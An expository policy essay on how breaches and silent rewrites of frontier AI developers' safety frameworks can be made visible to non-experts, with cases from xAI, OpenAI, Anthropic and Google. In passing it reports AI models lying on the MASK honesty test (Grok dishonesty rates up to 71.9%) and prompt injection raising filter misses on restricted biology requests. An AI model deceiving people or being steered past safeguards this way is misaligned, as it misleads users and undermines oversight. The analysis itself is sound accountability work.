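# Making broken AI safety commitments visible to people who are not experts

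## What counts as a broken safety commitment, and who would have to notice

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish promises about how they will handle severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks, or acting outside human control. Each developer sets out these promises in a safety framework, a document that explains what it will test its models for, what results will make it act, and what it will then do. Developers sometimes break a promise, miss its deadline or rewrite it, and few people outside the field find out.

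Legibility is how easily a person without technical training can tell that a company broke or changed a safety commitment, and how serious the matter is. It doesn't include whether anyone then holds the company accountable. Four devices might improve legibility. A developer can write *tripwire commitments*, promises of the form "if X happens, we will do Y by date Z", where X is something outsiders can observe. It can also publish a *change log* with each new version of its framework, listing what it altered. Watchdogs, meaning outside groups that monitor developers' commitments, can issue *breach notices*, short dated records of what a company promised and what happened instead. They can also compile a *safety index* that grades each developer.

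### How safety frameworks became standard

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, appeared in September 2023. OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind calls its own a Frontier Safety Framework, but most of these documents pair a threshold with a response. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

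The practice became a norm on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not.

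Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now refer to these documents (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), so a promise that began as voluntary can carry legal weight.

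### Five failures, not all of them breaches

Complaints about broken AI safety promises tend to mix five different things.

- A missed deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set itself 10 May 2025 as the date for a finalized framework and missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the findings of a watchdog called the Midas Project.
- A threshold crossed without the promised safeguard. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it rated High in cybersecurity, without safeguards that its framework required at that level; Fortune (2026) carried the allegation and OpenAI's denial.
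- An omitted or late report. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 with no safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.
- An unannounced rewriting, in which the promise changes and the developer does not point this out. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute comes close: OpenAI left the framework's wording alone and "clarified" its meaning in the safety report for the new model.
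- An announced weakening. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

A breach here is a failure to keep a published commitment, including its deadline. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline xAI had set for itself. Measured from the French summit, the delay was about six months. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which had all signed on the first day, had still published no framework at the end of 2025.

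When a model crosses a risk threshold, the developer breaks its promise only if it then fails to do what it said it would do. The Seoul text is confusing on this point because it describes thresholds as "breached" when a model becomes too risky. The second kind of failure therefore depends on how one reads the promise. OpenAI says the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, but it also conceded that its wording was ambiguous. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The article comes from the Midas Project's own outlet, and the Midas Project is a party to the dispute.

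A developer that publishes no report breaks a commitment only if it promised to publish one. xAI arguably did, since the Seoul signatories affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. But the text sets no deadline, so nobody can say when an unpublished report counts as missing rather than late.

The remaining two kinds depend on one clause in the Seoul commitments. Signatories said that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would tell the public and give reasons when this happened. A developer that openly loosens a promise before it falls due has therefore weakened it without breaking it. A developer that does so silently breaks its commitment to be transparent, even if its own framework reserves a right to revise. One could also argue that Anthropic's decision to drop a pause commitment conflicts with the Seoul promise not to build what one cannot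 make safe. One could reply that the clause on evolving approaches covers that promise too, and the text does not settle whether it does.

A company that expects to breach a commitment can revise the commitment first. Frameworks change often enough to make this a practical concern. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to version 3.4, five of them from 2026. A company can also decide that its model has not reached the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted by Gallagher, though he added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under the policy. Any remedy that detects only breaches will miss weakened commitments, and developers have a motive to weaken a commitment rather than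 breach it.

### Who could impose a cost

A sanction is a cost that somebody imposes on a developer because of a breach. Six audiences matter, and they hold very different means.

Customers can switch to another developer or ask for guarantees in the next contract. Investors can sell, stay out of a funding round, or demand better terms to compensate for the legal risk. Employees can resign, refuse a project, or speak in public, and even a few doing so may hurt a company, because developers compete for a small pool of researchers. Journalists can embarrass a company, but their larger role is to inform everyone else. Legislators can call executives to a hearing or write a law.

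Under California's act, regulators can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for departing from its own framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the successor to the August document, includes a declaration of compliance with the act. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The fine is also small. Gallagher compares the maximum with a $730 billion valuation for OpenAI, which is about 730,000 times as large.

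Only the regulator needs a breach in the strict sense to act. Customers, investors and staff can punish an announced weakening of a commitment just as hard, if they hear of it, mind, and have somewhere else to go. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) observe in *Full Disclosure*, their study of disclosure laws, that information does little for people who believe they have few real choices. Labels on hazardous workplace chemicals had little impact partly because workers found it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use other substances. Customers who think every AI developer bends its rules are in a similar position.

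### From promise to punishment

The same three scholars offer the best available model of how public information changes a company's conduct. Their subject is "targeted transparency", meaning laws that force organizations to publish specific facts in the hope that the public's reaction will push them to improve. They describe an *action cycle*, which Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, break into six parts:

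1. A transparency system exists.
2. It produces new information.
3. Users perceive the information and weigh it.
4. Users act differently.
5. The disclosing organization perceives the change in their behaviour and weighs it.
6. The organization responds.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are a simple example of the cycle. An inspector scores the kitchen, and the restaurant posts an A, B or C in its window. Some diners avoid restaurants with a C, so the owner sees sales fall and cleans the kitchen.

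Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy's *effects*, which are any changes in what people do, from its *effectiveness*, which is whether those changes serve the policy's purpose. Shoppers who read a nutrition label and switch to biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat have responded to the label without lowering their risk of heart disease. Likewise, a developer that responds to criticism by writing vaguer promises has changed its behavior in a way that works against the purpose of the criticism.

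Fung and colleagues name three conditions that information must meet to affect people's decisions. It must be useful for something they already want, fit how they make decisions (the right format, at the right time and place), and be understandable to them. The company reacts only to people's responses that affect its core goals, such as profit, market share and reputation.

This cycle doesn't fully fit AI commitments. Restaurants are required to have a grade, but no inspector visits a frontier developer and posts the result, so somebody has to establish that a breach occurred before the cycle can start. With that added, there are six steps: an outsider can check the promise, somebody detects the failure, somebody declares it a breach, an audience notices, the audience understands, and the company faces consequences. Each step can fail separately, and there are already examples of this in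 AI.

The Seoul signatories agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Yet Stelling and colleagues, who assessed all twelve frameworks, found that most developers attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development. If a company says only that it may consider pausing, nobody can show that it broke its commitment by not pausing. A numerical threshold makes a breach easier to check, but only if it is clear which models the threshold covers. In its August 2025 framework, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

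People outside a company often have only limited evidence of whether it has broken a commitment. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, from which Gallagher infers that users had probably been running a new model all along. The inference is reasonable, but outsiders had no firmer evidence than the jump in a public score and the timing of the release.

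Then somebody has to declare the breach. In July 2026 two critics told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development continues. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed this. He could do little more than ask, because OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and no independent body settles disagreements.

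The three conditions in *Full Disclosure* apply most directly to noticing and understanding a broken commitment. In the introduction to its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", but it did not admit until page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A reader who got that far would still have needed to know that a misalignment safeguard is a measure against a model that deceives its developers or works against them. The last step goes beyond criticism and requires the company to lose customers, staff, capital or freedom to operate.

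### Why repairing one step may change little

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps has a 0.7 chance of succeeding once the steps before it have succeeded. Nobody has measured these figures. The chance that a breach has consequences for the company is then 0.7 to the sixth power, about 0.12, or roughly one in eight. If one step never failed, the chance would rise only to 0.7 to the fifth power, about 0.17, or roughly one in six.

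Finding the weakest step first is useful because perfecting a step that works with probability p multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/p. If every step works with probability 0.7, perfecting any one of them raises the overall chance by 43%. But if five steps are at 0.7 and the sixth is at 0.1, the overall chance is 0.017. Perfecting one of the five stronger steps raises it only to 0.024, while perfecting the weakest raises it to 0.17.

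Some of the factors the model leaves out favour the remedies. One remedy may repair several steps. There is also more than one audience. If two audiences could each notice, understand and penalise a broken commitment, independently and with the same 0.7 chance at each step, the overall chance would rise from 0.12 to 0.19, a bigger gain than from perfecting any single step. Real audiences read the same news, so the true gain would be smaller. Companies also sometimes act before information about them is published. Fung and colleagues note that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their releases came out. Fear of a penalty may therefore deter developers even if the full chain of steps is seldom completed.

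The four remedies work on different links:

| Remedy | Who produces it | Steps it should repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tripwire commitment | The developer | Checking, detecting, understanding |
| Change log | The developer | Detecting and declaring, for revisions |
| Breach notice | A watchdog | Declaring, noticing |
| Safety index | A watchdog or research group | Noticing, understanding |

A tripwire states in plain words, before anything goes wrong, what would count as failure. Change logs are the only one of the four that directly address the rewriting and weakening of commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that without them outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat. A breach notice gives a journalist or a legislator's aide a dated claim to cite, along with the company's reply. A letter grade reaches people who will never read a framework, but it leaves out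 the underlying detail. None of the four acts directly on the sixth step, because the consequences have to come from an audience with both a reason and the means to impose them.

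## Writing a commitment so that anyone can see when it is broken

Tripwire commitments grew out of if-then commitments, which *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains for readers new to the field. Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or development if it needs more time to build them.

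In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer with such a model may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so closely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even store it. Karnofsky hoped this form of commitment would suit both people who expect such models soon and people who think they will never exist, since the second group would be agreeing to little more than testing.

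He calls X a tripwire capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six:

- helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state make far more damaging ones
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the effect it has
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities
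- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself

To qualify, a capability had to create a plausible threat that was hard to guard against, with a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage or a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion. It also had to be something that might emerge fairly soon and that people could design a test for.

Testing is the difficult part. In the ideal experiment, untrained people would try to build the weapon with an AI model and some basic equipment, but nobody can responsibly run that experiment. Developers mostly use question sets instead. A model that does badly on easy questions probably can't guide an amateur through the whole job, but a good score is only weak evidence that it can. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task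 as difficult as making the weapon. He also recommended a buffer, so that the developer acts when a model gets near the tripwire.

All of this can happen inside the company. The developer runs the test, reads the result and decides what it means, and Karnofsky deliberately left enforcement, transparency and accountability out of his sketch. A commitment that outsiders can check needs six parts:

- **A trigger outsiders can observe**, such as a published test score or a release. "If we conclude that a model is dangerous" doesn't qualify, because only the company knows what it has concluded.
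- **A number**, together with the test it refers to and the models it covers.
- **A date**, or a time limit that starts when the trigger occurs.
- **A named action**, such as withdrawing a model from sale.
- **A named person** who has to carry out the action or explain why it didn't happen.
- **A place** where the company will publish the result, good or bad. Otherwise silence could mean that the model passed, that it failed or that nobody ran the test.

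### How far current frameworks are from this

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

Developers are especially weak at putting numbers on their commitments. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most developers also say only that they "may consider" the promised action. They scored poorly on assigning a responsible person too. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail.

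These figures describe what companies wrote, so a company with a low score might still behave carefully. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring takes judgment and that low scores may be natural in a young field. Vague wording may also be a practical response to technical uncertainty. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the vagueness is avoidable. The equivalent figure for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, is only 39%, so there is less good practice to copy on thresholds.

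### Rewriting one clause

Under the framework it published in August 2025, xAI (2025) "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it determines that leaving the system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event". The shutdown would last until xAI has a more targeted response. This clause permits a shutdown but doesn't require one, so xAI could leave a system running throughout a disaster without breaking it. Five edits would turn the clause into a commitment that anyone can tell has been broken.

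1. **Replace "may" with "will".** *If we determine that running a system would materially and unjustifiably raise the risk of a catastrophe, we will shut it down.* xAI now owes the public an action, but only after reaching a private conclusion.
2. **Replace the private conclusion with an event.** xAI already has a suitable test, a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions that it developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. *If an outside tester finds that a Grok model fails our restricted biology and chemistry test, we will shut it down.*
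3. **Add a number and say what it covers.** xAI's framework allows it to deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. The same figure can serve here. *If any Grok model open to the public answers 5% or more of the questions, in any mode and including disguised versions, we will shut it down.*
4. **Add a deadline and a condition for switching the model back on.** "Until we have a more targeted response" lets xAI decide for itself when the problem is over. A second test by the same tester does not.
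5. **Name a person and a place.**

The finished clause might read:

> If an outside tester finds that any Grok model open to the public answers 5% or more of our restricted biology and chemistry questions, including disguised versions, in any mode, we will switch that model off within 72 hours of receiving the result. It will stay off until the same tester finds a rate below 5%. [Name], our head of safety, is responsible for this. We will publish every result, pass or fail, at [web page] within seven days.

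The 72 hours and seven days are only examples, and xAI would have to give the tester access to the questions. A reader doesn't need to know chemistry to tell whether the company kept this promise. But the new clause covers only one danger, while the original covers any catastrophe, so a sensible company would keep both.

The words "disguised versions" matter because xAI never said whether its limit of 1 in 20 counts disguised requests. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the safety report for a later model, says the company's filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when the requests came with a prompt injection, which is text meant to override the system's instructions. The limit, equal to 5%, falls between these figures. Also, the limit is on what the system answers, while the report gives what the filter lets through, some of which the model may still refuse. Readers therefore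 can't tell from these figures whether xAI met its limit.

### xAI's limit on lying

The August framework contained a second number that was much easier to check. xAI's criterion for deployment was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". In the MASK test, the tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and records its answer, then asks in a neutral setting what the model believes and compares the two. The score is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so a higher score is worse.

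Accounts of the case disagree about what the numbers measure. Gallagher gives Grok 4.1 Thinking "an honesty rate of 49%", but xAI lists 0.49 as the model's dishonesty rate, as does the technology news site The Decoder in *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. The difference determines whether the model passed. xAI defines honesty as one minus the lying rate, so a model that was honest 49% of the time would have lied 51% of the time and failed. All the figures below are rates of lying.

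| Model | Date of safety report | Lying rate on MASK | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | Before 17 November 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | Before 17 November 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
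| Grok 4.20, single-agent | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

Six days after xAI published the limit, Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it. The model may have been in use earlier, since xAI said at launch that it had "quietly released" the model the week before under the codename sonic.

The reported defence, that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, is more direct than xAI's own text. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) never mentions the limit. In it, xAI says the result does not pose "serious concerns" because it doesn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But xAI also says it ran the tests because people can use the model for general-purpose chat.

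In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses developers' safety practices, objected that the limit did not depend on a model's abilities or use. The site republished its critique about a week later and added that xAI had not replied. On a plain reading, the release broke the commitment. xAI could have pointed out that its framework describes thresholds it "may utilize" and calls MASK an example of a benchmark it "may use", but the sentence that sets the limit has no such qualification.

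In a second case, xAI cannot argue that the model is meant for coding, because Grok 4 Fast is a general model. Its 63% figure comes from Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, which recommends turning reasoning on to reduce the lying. If xAI also offered the model without reasoning, it broke the limit again.

Grok 4.1 Thinking narrowly passed with a score of 49%. If we treat MASK's 1,000 questions as a sample of the situations in which a model might lie, the standard error of that score is the square root of 0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% range is roughly 46% to 52%, so the result doesn't rule out that the model lies more than half the time. The 71.9% score is more than ten standard errors above the limit, too far for sampling error to be a plausible explanation. A buffer like the one Karnofsky recommended, such as requiring a score below 45%, would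 have stopped both versions of Grok 4.1.

After that the number became harder to use. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a "modified version" of MASK without describing the modification. It gives no score for the model's multi-agent mode, in which several copies work together, because the test interferes with the instructions of the individual agents. The framework xAI (2025) had issued in December still contained the limit, but without a score nobody outside the company could tell whether that mode complied. On 30 June, xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that has no numerical limit, does not mention MASK, and requires only that xAI determine that the risks are acceptable.

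For ten months, anyone who could compare two numbers could check xAI's promise, and outsiders with no access to the company spotted a breach almost at once. But that doesn't mean the promise protected anyone, because a promise can be easy to check and still rely on the wrong measure. AI Lab Watch argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, where an AI system works against the people in charge of it.

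### A number that nobody could check

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment, its research programme on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge had a number and a clear purpose, and a member of the public could repeat it accurately. But OpenAI didn't commit to reporting its progress. Outsiders didn't know how much computing power the company had, how much the researchers received, or how much they should have received by any given month.

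One more sentence would have improved the commitment, for instance a promise to publish every January the total, the amount used for superalignment and the name of the person who checked the figures. If OpenAI had objected that the total was a commercial secret, it could have published only the percentage and had an auditor confirm it. Either way, a missing January report would have been a visible breach, even to people who didn't know how much computing power was the right amount.

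### Limits that the current model already meets

A company that writes its own limit can choose one it expects to meet. When xAI promised to keep the rate of lying below 50%, Grok 4's rate was 43%. Grok 4's safety report has the same date as the framework, so xAI almost certainly knew that the model was under the limit.

One way to set a limit, proposed by Stelling and colleagues, is for developers to decide how much risk they will tolerate, model how the harm could come about, and derive a threshold from that with a safety margin. This is sound where somebody can do the modelling. But nobody knows what rate of lying on a test makes a model dangerous, and a company that waited to find out would publish no limit. Even a lenient limit can stop later models from getting worse, and a later xAI model exceeded the company's lenient limit within a week. A more modest rule is to print the current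 model's score beside the limit, so that readers can see how much room the company has left itself, and to give a date on which the limit will tighten.

### Arguments over which models count

xAI's dispute was about scope, as was OpenAI's over GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies tend to define scope by what a model is for, which they can redescribe after seeing a bad result. Whether people outside the company can use a model is a fact that anyone can check. A commitment should therefore cover every model open to outsiders, in every mode, and name the version of the test. It should also say what happens if the test can't run, as with Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode. The simplest rule is that no score counts as a fail until the company publishes an explanation.

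Broad rules will sometimes apply to harmless models. xAI could argue that Grok Code Fast 1 was one of them, since it reported that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in every dangerous skill it measured. But Gallagher says that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. Exceptions are reasonable if the company announces them before the release and gives its reasons. If it announces one only after a failed test, people may suspect that it made up the reason to excuse the result.

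### Promises that companies drop when they bind

Good wording can't stop a company from deleting a promise, as Anthropic did with its unilateral pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy came from more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organization, identifies two justifications for the change.

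The main argument against Anthropic pausing alone is competition. The danger from AI depends on what all frontier developers do, so if only Anthropic paused, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky had defended the factual premise, that others would keep going, in an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that even if everyone who shared his fears left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others want to win. He isn't a neutral witness, since he had joined Anthropic that year and his wife is a co-founder and its president.

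The other justification concerns honesty. When crossing a threshold triggers a very expensive response, a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed it. Karnofsky described this as an "enormous amount of pressure", and it could leave the public with a misleading picture of the risk. His account of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), plays down the loss. He writes that influencing public policy didn't depend on "commitments being ironclad". He had hoped that governments with enough political will would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum for regulation, and thought those practices might be the best available if that will was lacking.

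Critics replied that Anthropic had led people to expect more than this. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and asked to be held to it. Someone in the same discussion said Karnofsky's own comments had been consistent over time, and someone else disputed this, citing his 2024 paper on if-then commitments among other writings. In that paper he said that a developer without the necessary safeguards should neither release nor store a dangerous model, though he also hoped that regulators might eventually enforce such rules. Another critic, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to its promises. For example, a researcher who took a job there because of the pause pledge can't easily undo that choice.

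The competition argument is hard to dismiss, but it applies to nearly any unilateral promise that puts a company at a disadvantage, and competitors already existed in 2023. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. If this was that easy to predict, Anthropic could have said from the start that its pledge depended on what other companies did.

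The honesty argument identifies a real problem, but dropping the consequence is only one solution. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have been difficult, since no independent body had the authority or the access to do it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes part of the way by providing for outside review of the company's risk reports. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A conditional pledge can still work as a tripwire if outsiders can check the condition, for example "we will pause if these three named companies have published the same limit".

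### Whether clear promises discourage companies from promising

If clear promises embarrass the companies that make them, companies may learn not to make them. A simple model helps to show when this would happen. A company gains B from making a promise, which will one day bind with probability p. If it binds, the company must either keep it and lose C, or break it and lose S if people notice, which they do with probability q. The company chooses the option with the smaller expected loss, so it makes the promise if B is larger than p × min(C, qS).

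Suppose B = 10, p = 0.2 and S = 60, all invented figures, and making a breach easier to see raises q from 0.3 to 0.9. The average cost of breaking the promise then rises from 18 to 54. A company that would have to pay 100 to keep the promise would previously have made it, at an expected cost of 3.6 (0.2 × 18), and broken it. Now its expected cost is 10.8 (0.2 × 54), which is more than B, so it makes no promise. A company that would have to pay 40 would also have planned to break the promise before. Now keeping it is cheaper than breaking it, and the expected cost is 8 (0.2 × 40), which is less than B, so the company makes the promise and intends to keep it. In this model, the only promises that disappear are ones the company would have broken.

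Companies can't be sure in advance what drawbacks keeping a promise will have. Anthropic, for example, says it found that the drawbacks of pausing alone would outweigh the benefits. Careful companies also have to worry about being falsely accused of breaking a promise. Precise wording makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The evidence so far is thin and mixed. According to Gallagher, Anthropic responded to California's law by publishing a separate compliance document, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, and kept its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, where the law didn't apply to them. This suggests that the threat of a fine makes companies write vaguer commitments. But in December 2025, four months after critics had pointed out the breach, xAI kept its 50% limit in a document it wrote to comply with the same law. It removed the limit the following June without explaining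 why in the new text, so it is unclear whether the reason was embarrassment, European rules or doubts about the test.

Some clear promises are so easy to keep that companies have few grounds to refuse them. A promise to publish every model's score within 14 days of release, whatever the score, is as easy to check as a promise to pause and much easier to keep. It also gives a company less incentive to declare that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since the company only has to publish a bad result, not shut the model down. Promises that are harder to keep could come with an expiry date. If a company commits to a limit for twelve months at a time, everyone knows in advance the day by which it must renew the limit or let it lapse.

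## Recording every change to a safety framework

When a company loosens a promise, moves it to another document or lets it lapse, the public has to compare two long texts to find the change. A complete change log saves readers that work. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) was the first attempt to measure how complete these logs are. Zhu gathered the retrievable versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions.

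### Four ways to account for a revision

Seven of the twelve developers have revised their frameworks at least once, making nineteen revisions in all. They explained them in four ways.

| Form of account | Revisions | What a lay reader can learn | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redline, a marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion | 5, all by Anthropic | Exactly which words changed | Which edits matter, and whether a promise became weaker |
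| Itemised list | 6 | The changes the company chose to list | Anything it left off |
| Narrative, usually a blog post | 4 | The company's reasons and main themes | The individual promises that changed under each theme |
| Nothing | 4, all by xAI | That a new document exists | Everything else |

Accounts in the same form vary greatly in quality. Meta's list of changes for its 2026 revision includes the line "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" A reader has to know that "High" describes a model that could significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, but the rest is clear. Meta used to promise not to release such a model, and now it may release one if safeguards reduce the risk.

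Google DeepMind's announcement of its September 2025 revision was much less helpful. The old text's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new text removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates". According to Zhu, the announcement described these definitions as "sharpened", so someone who read only the announcement would have wrongly expected the new text to be more precise.

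xAI's revision of June 2026, which removed its limit on lying, made 44 changes of substance, and xAI published no account of any of them.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union both have rules about revising safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so each developer has to judge for itself when the duty applies. The publication clause also doesn't require developers to keep the old version online, though anyone checking the justification would need it.

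The European rule is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). For every update, material or not, a company that has signed the Code must write a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. It must also give the EU's AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, the company must assess its framework, including any times it failed to follow its own rules and why.

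In some ways the European duty is stricter, but it mainly requires companies to inform the regulator. Signatories have to publish only a summary of their framework and its updates, with sensitive material removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can also decline to sign the Code and show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The same guide gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules.

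Neither rule requires a company to list its changes one by one. Microsoft's change log for its February 2026 revision contains the line "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That arguably covers how the framework changed and why, as the EU asks, and offers a justification, as California asks. But readers can't tell from that line that Microsoft will now review its framework less often. Microsoft previously promised a discussion every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve.

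### Counting what the accounts leave out

Zhu examined twelve of the nineteen revisions commitment by commitment, counting as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to do something, whether it uses "must", "aims to" or "may". Zhu coded each commitment in the older version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated (moved to another document or to a section of non-binding recommendations). Commitments that first appeared in the newer version were coded as added. This produced 710 coded commitments.

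A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who carries it out
- how strongly it binds
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, and rewording a sentence at the same strength is not.

For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's own account and nothing else. A change was *announced* if that reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was *partly announced* if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not what had happened to it. Otherwise it was *silent*. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify, and it comes in two versions:

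- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its safety framework between version 2.2 and version 3.0, and one of them dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. It announced 28 of the changes, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Anthropic did not mention, is 31% (27 of 86).

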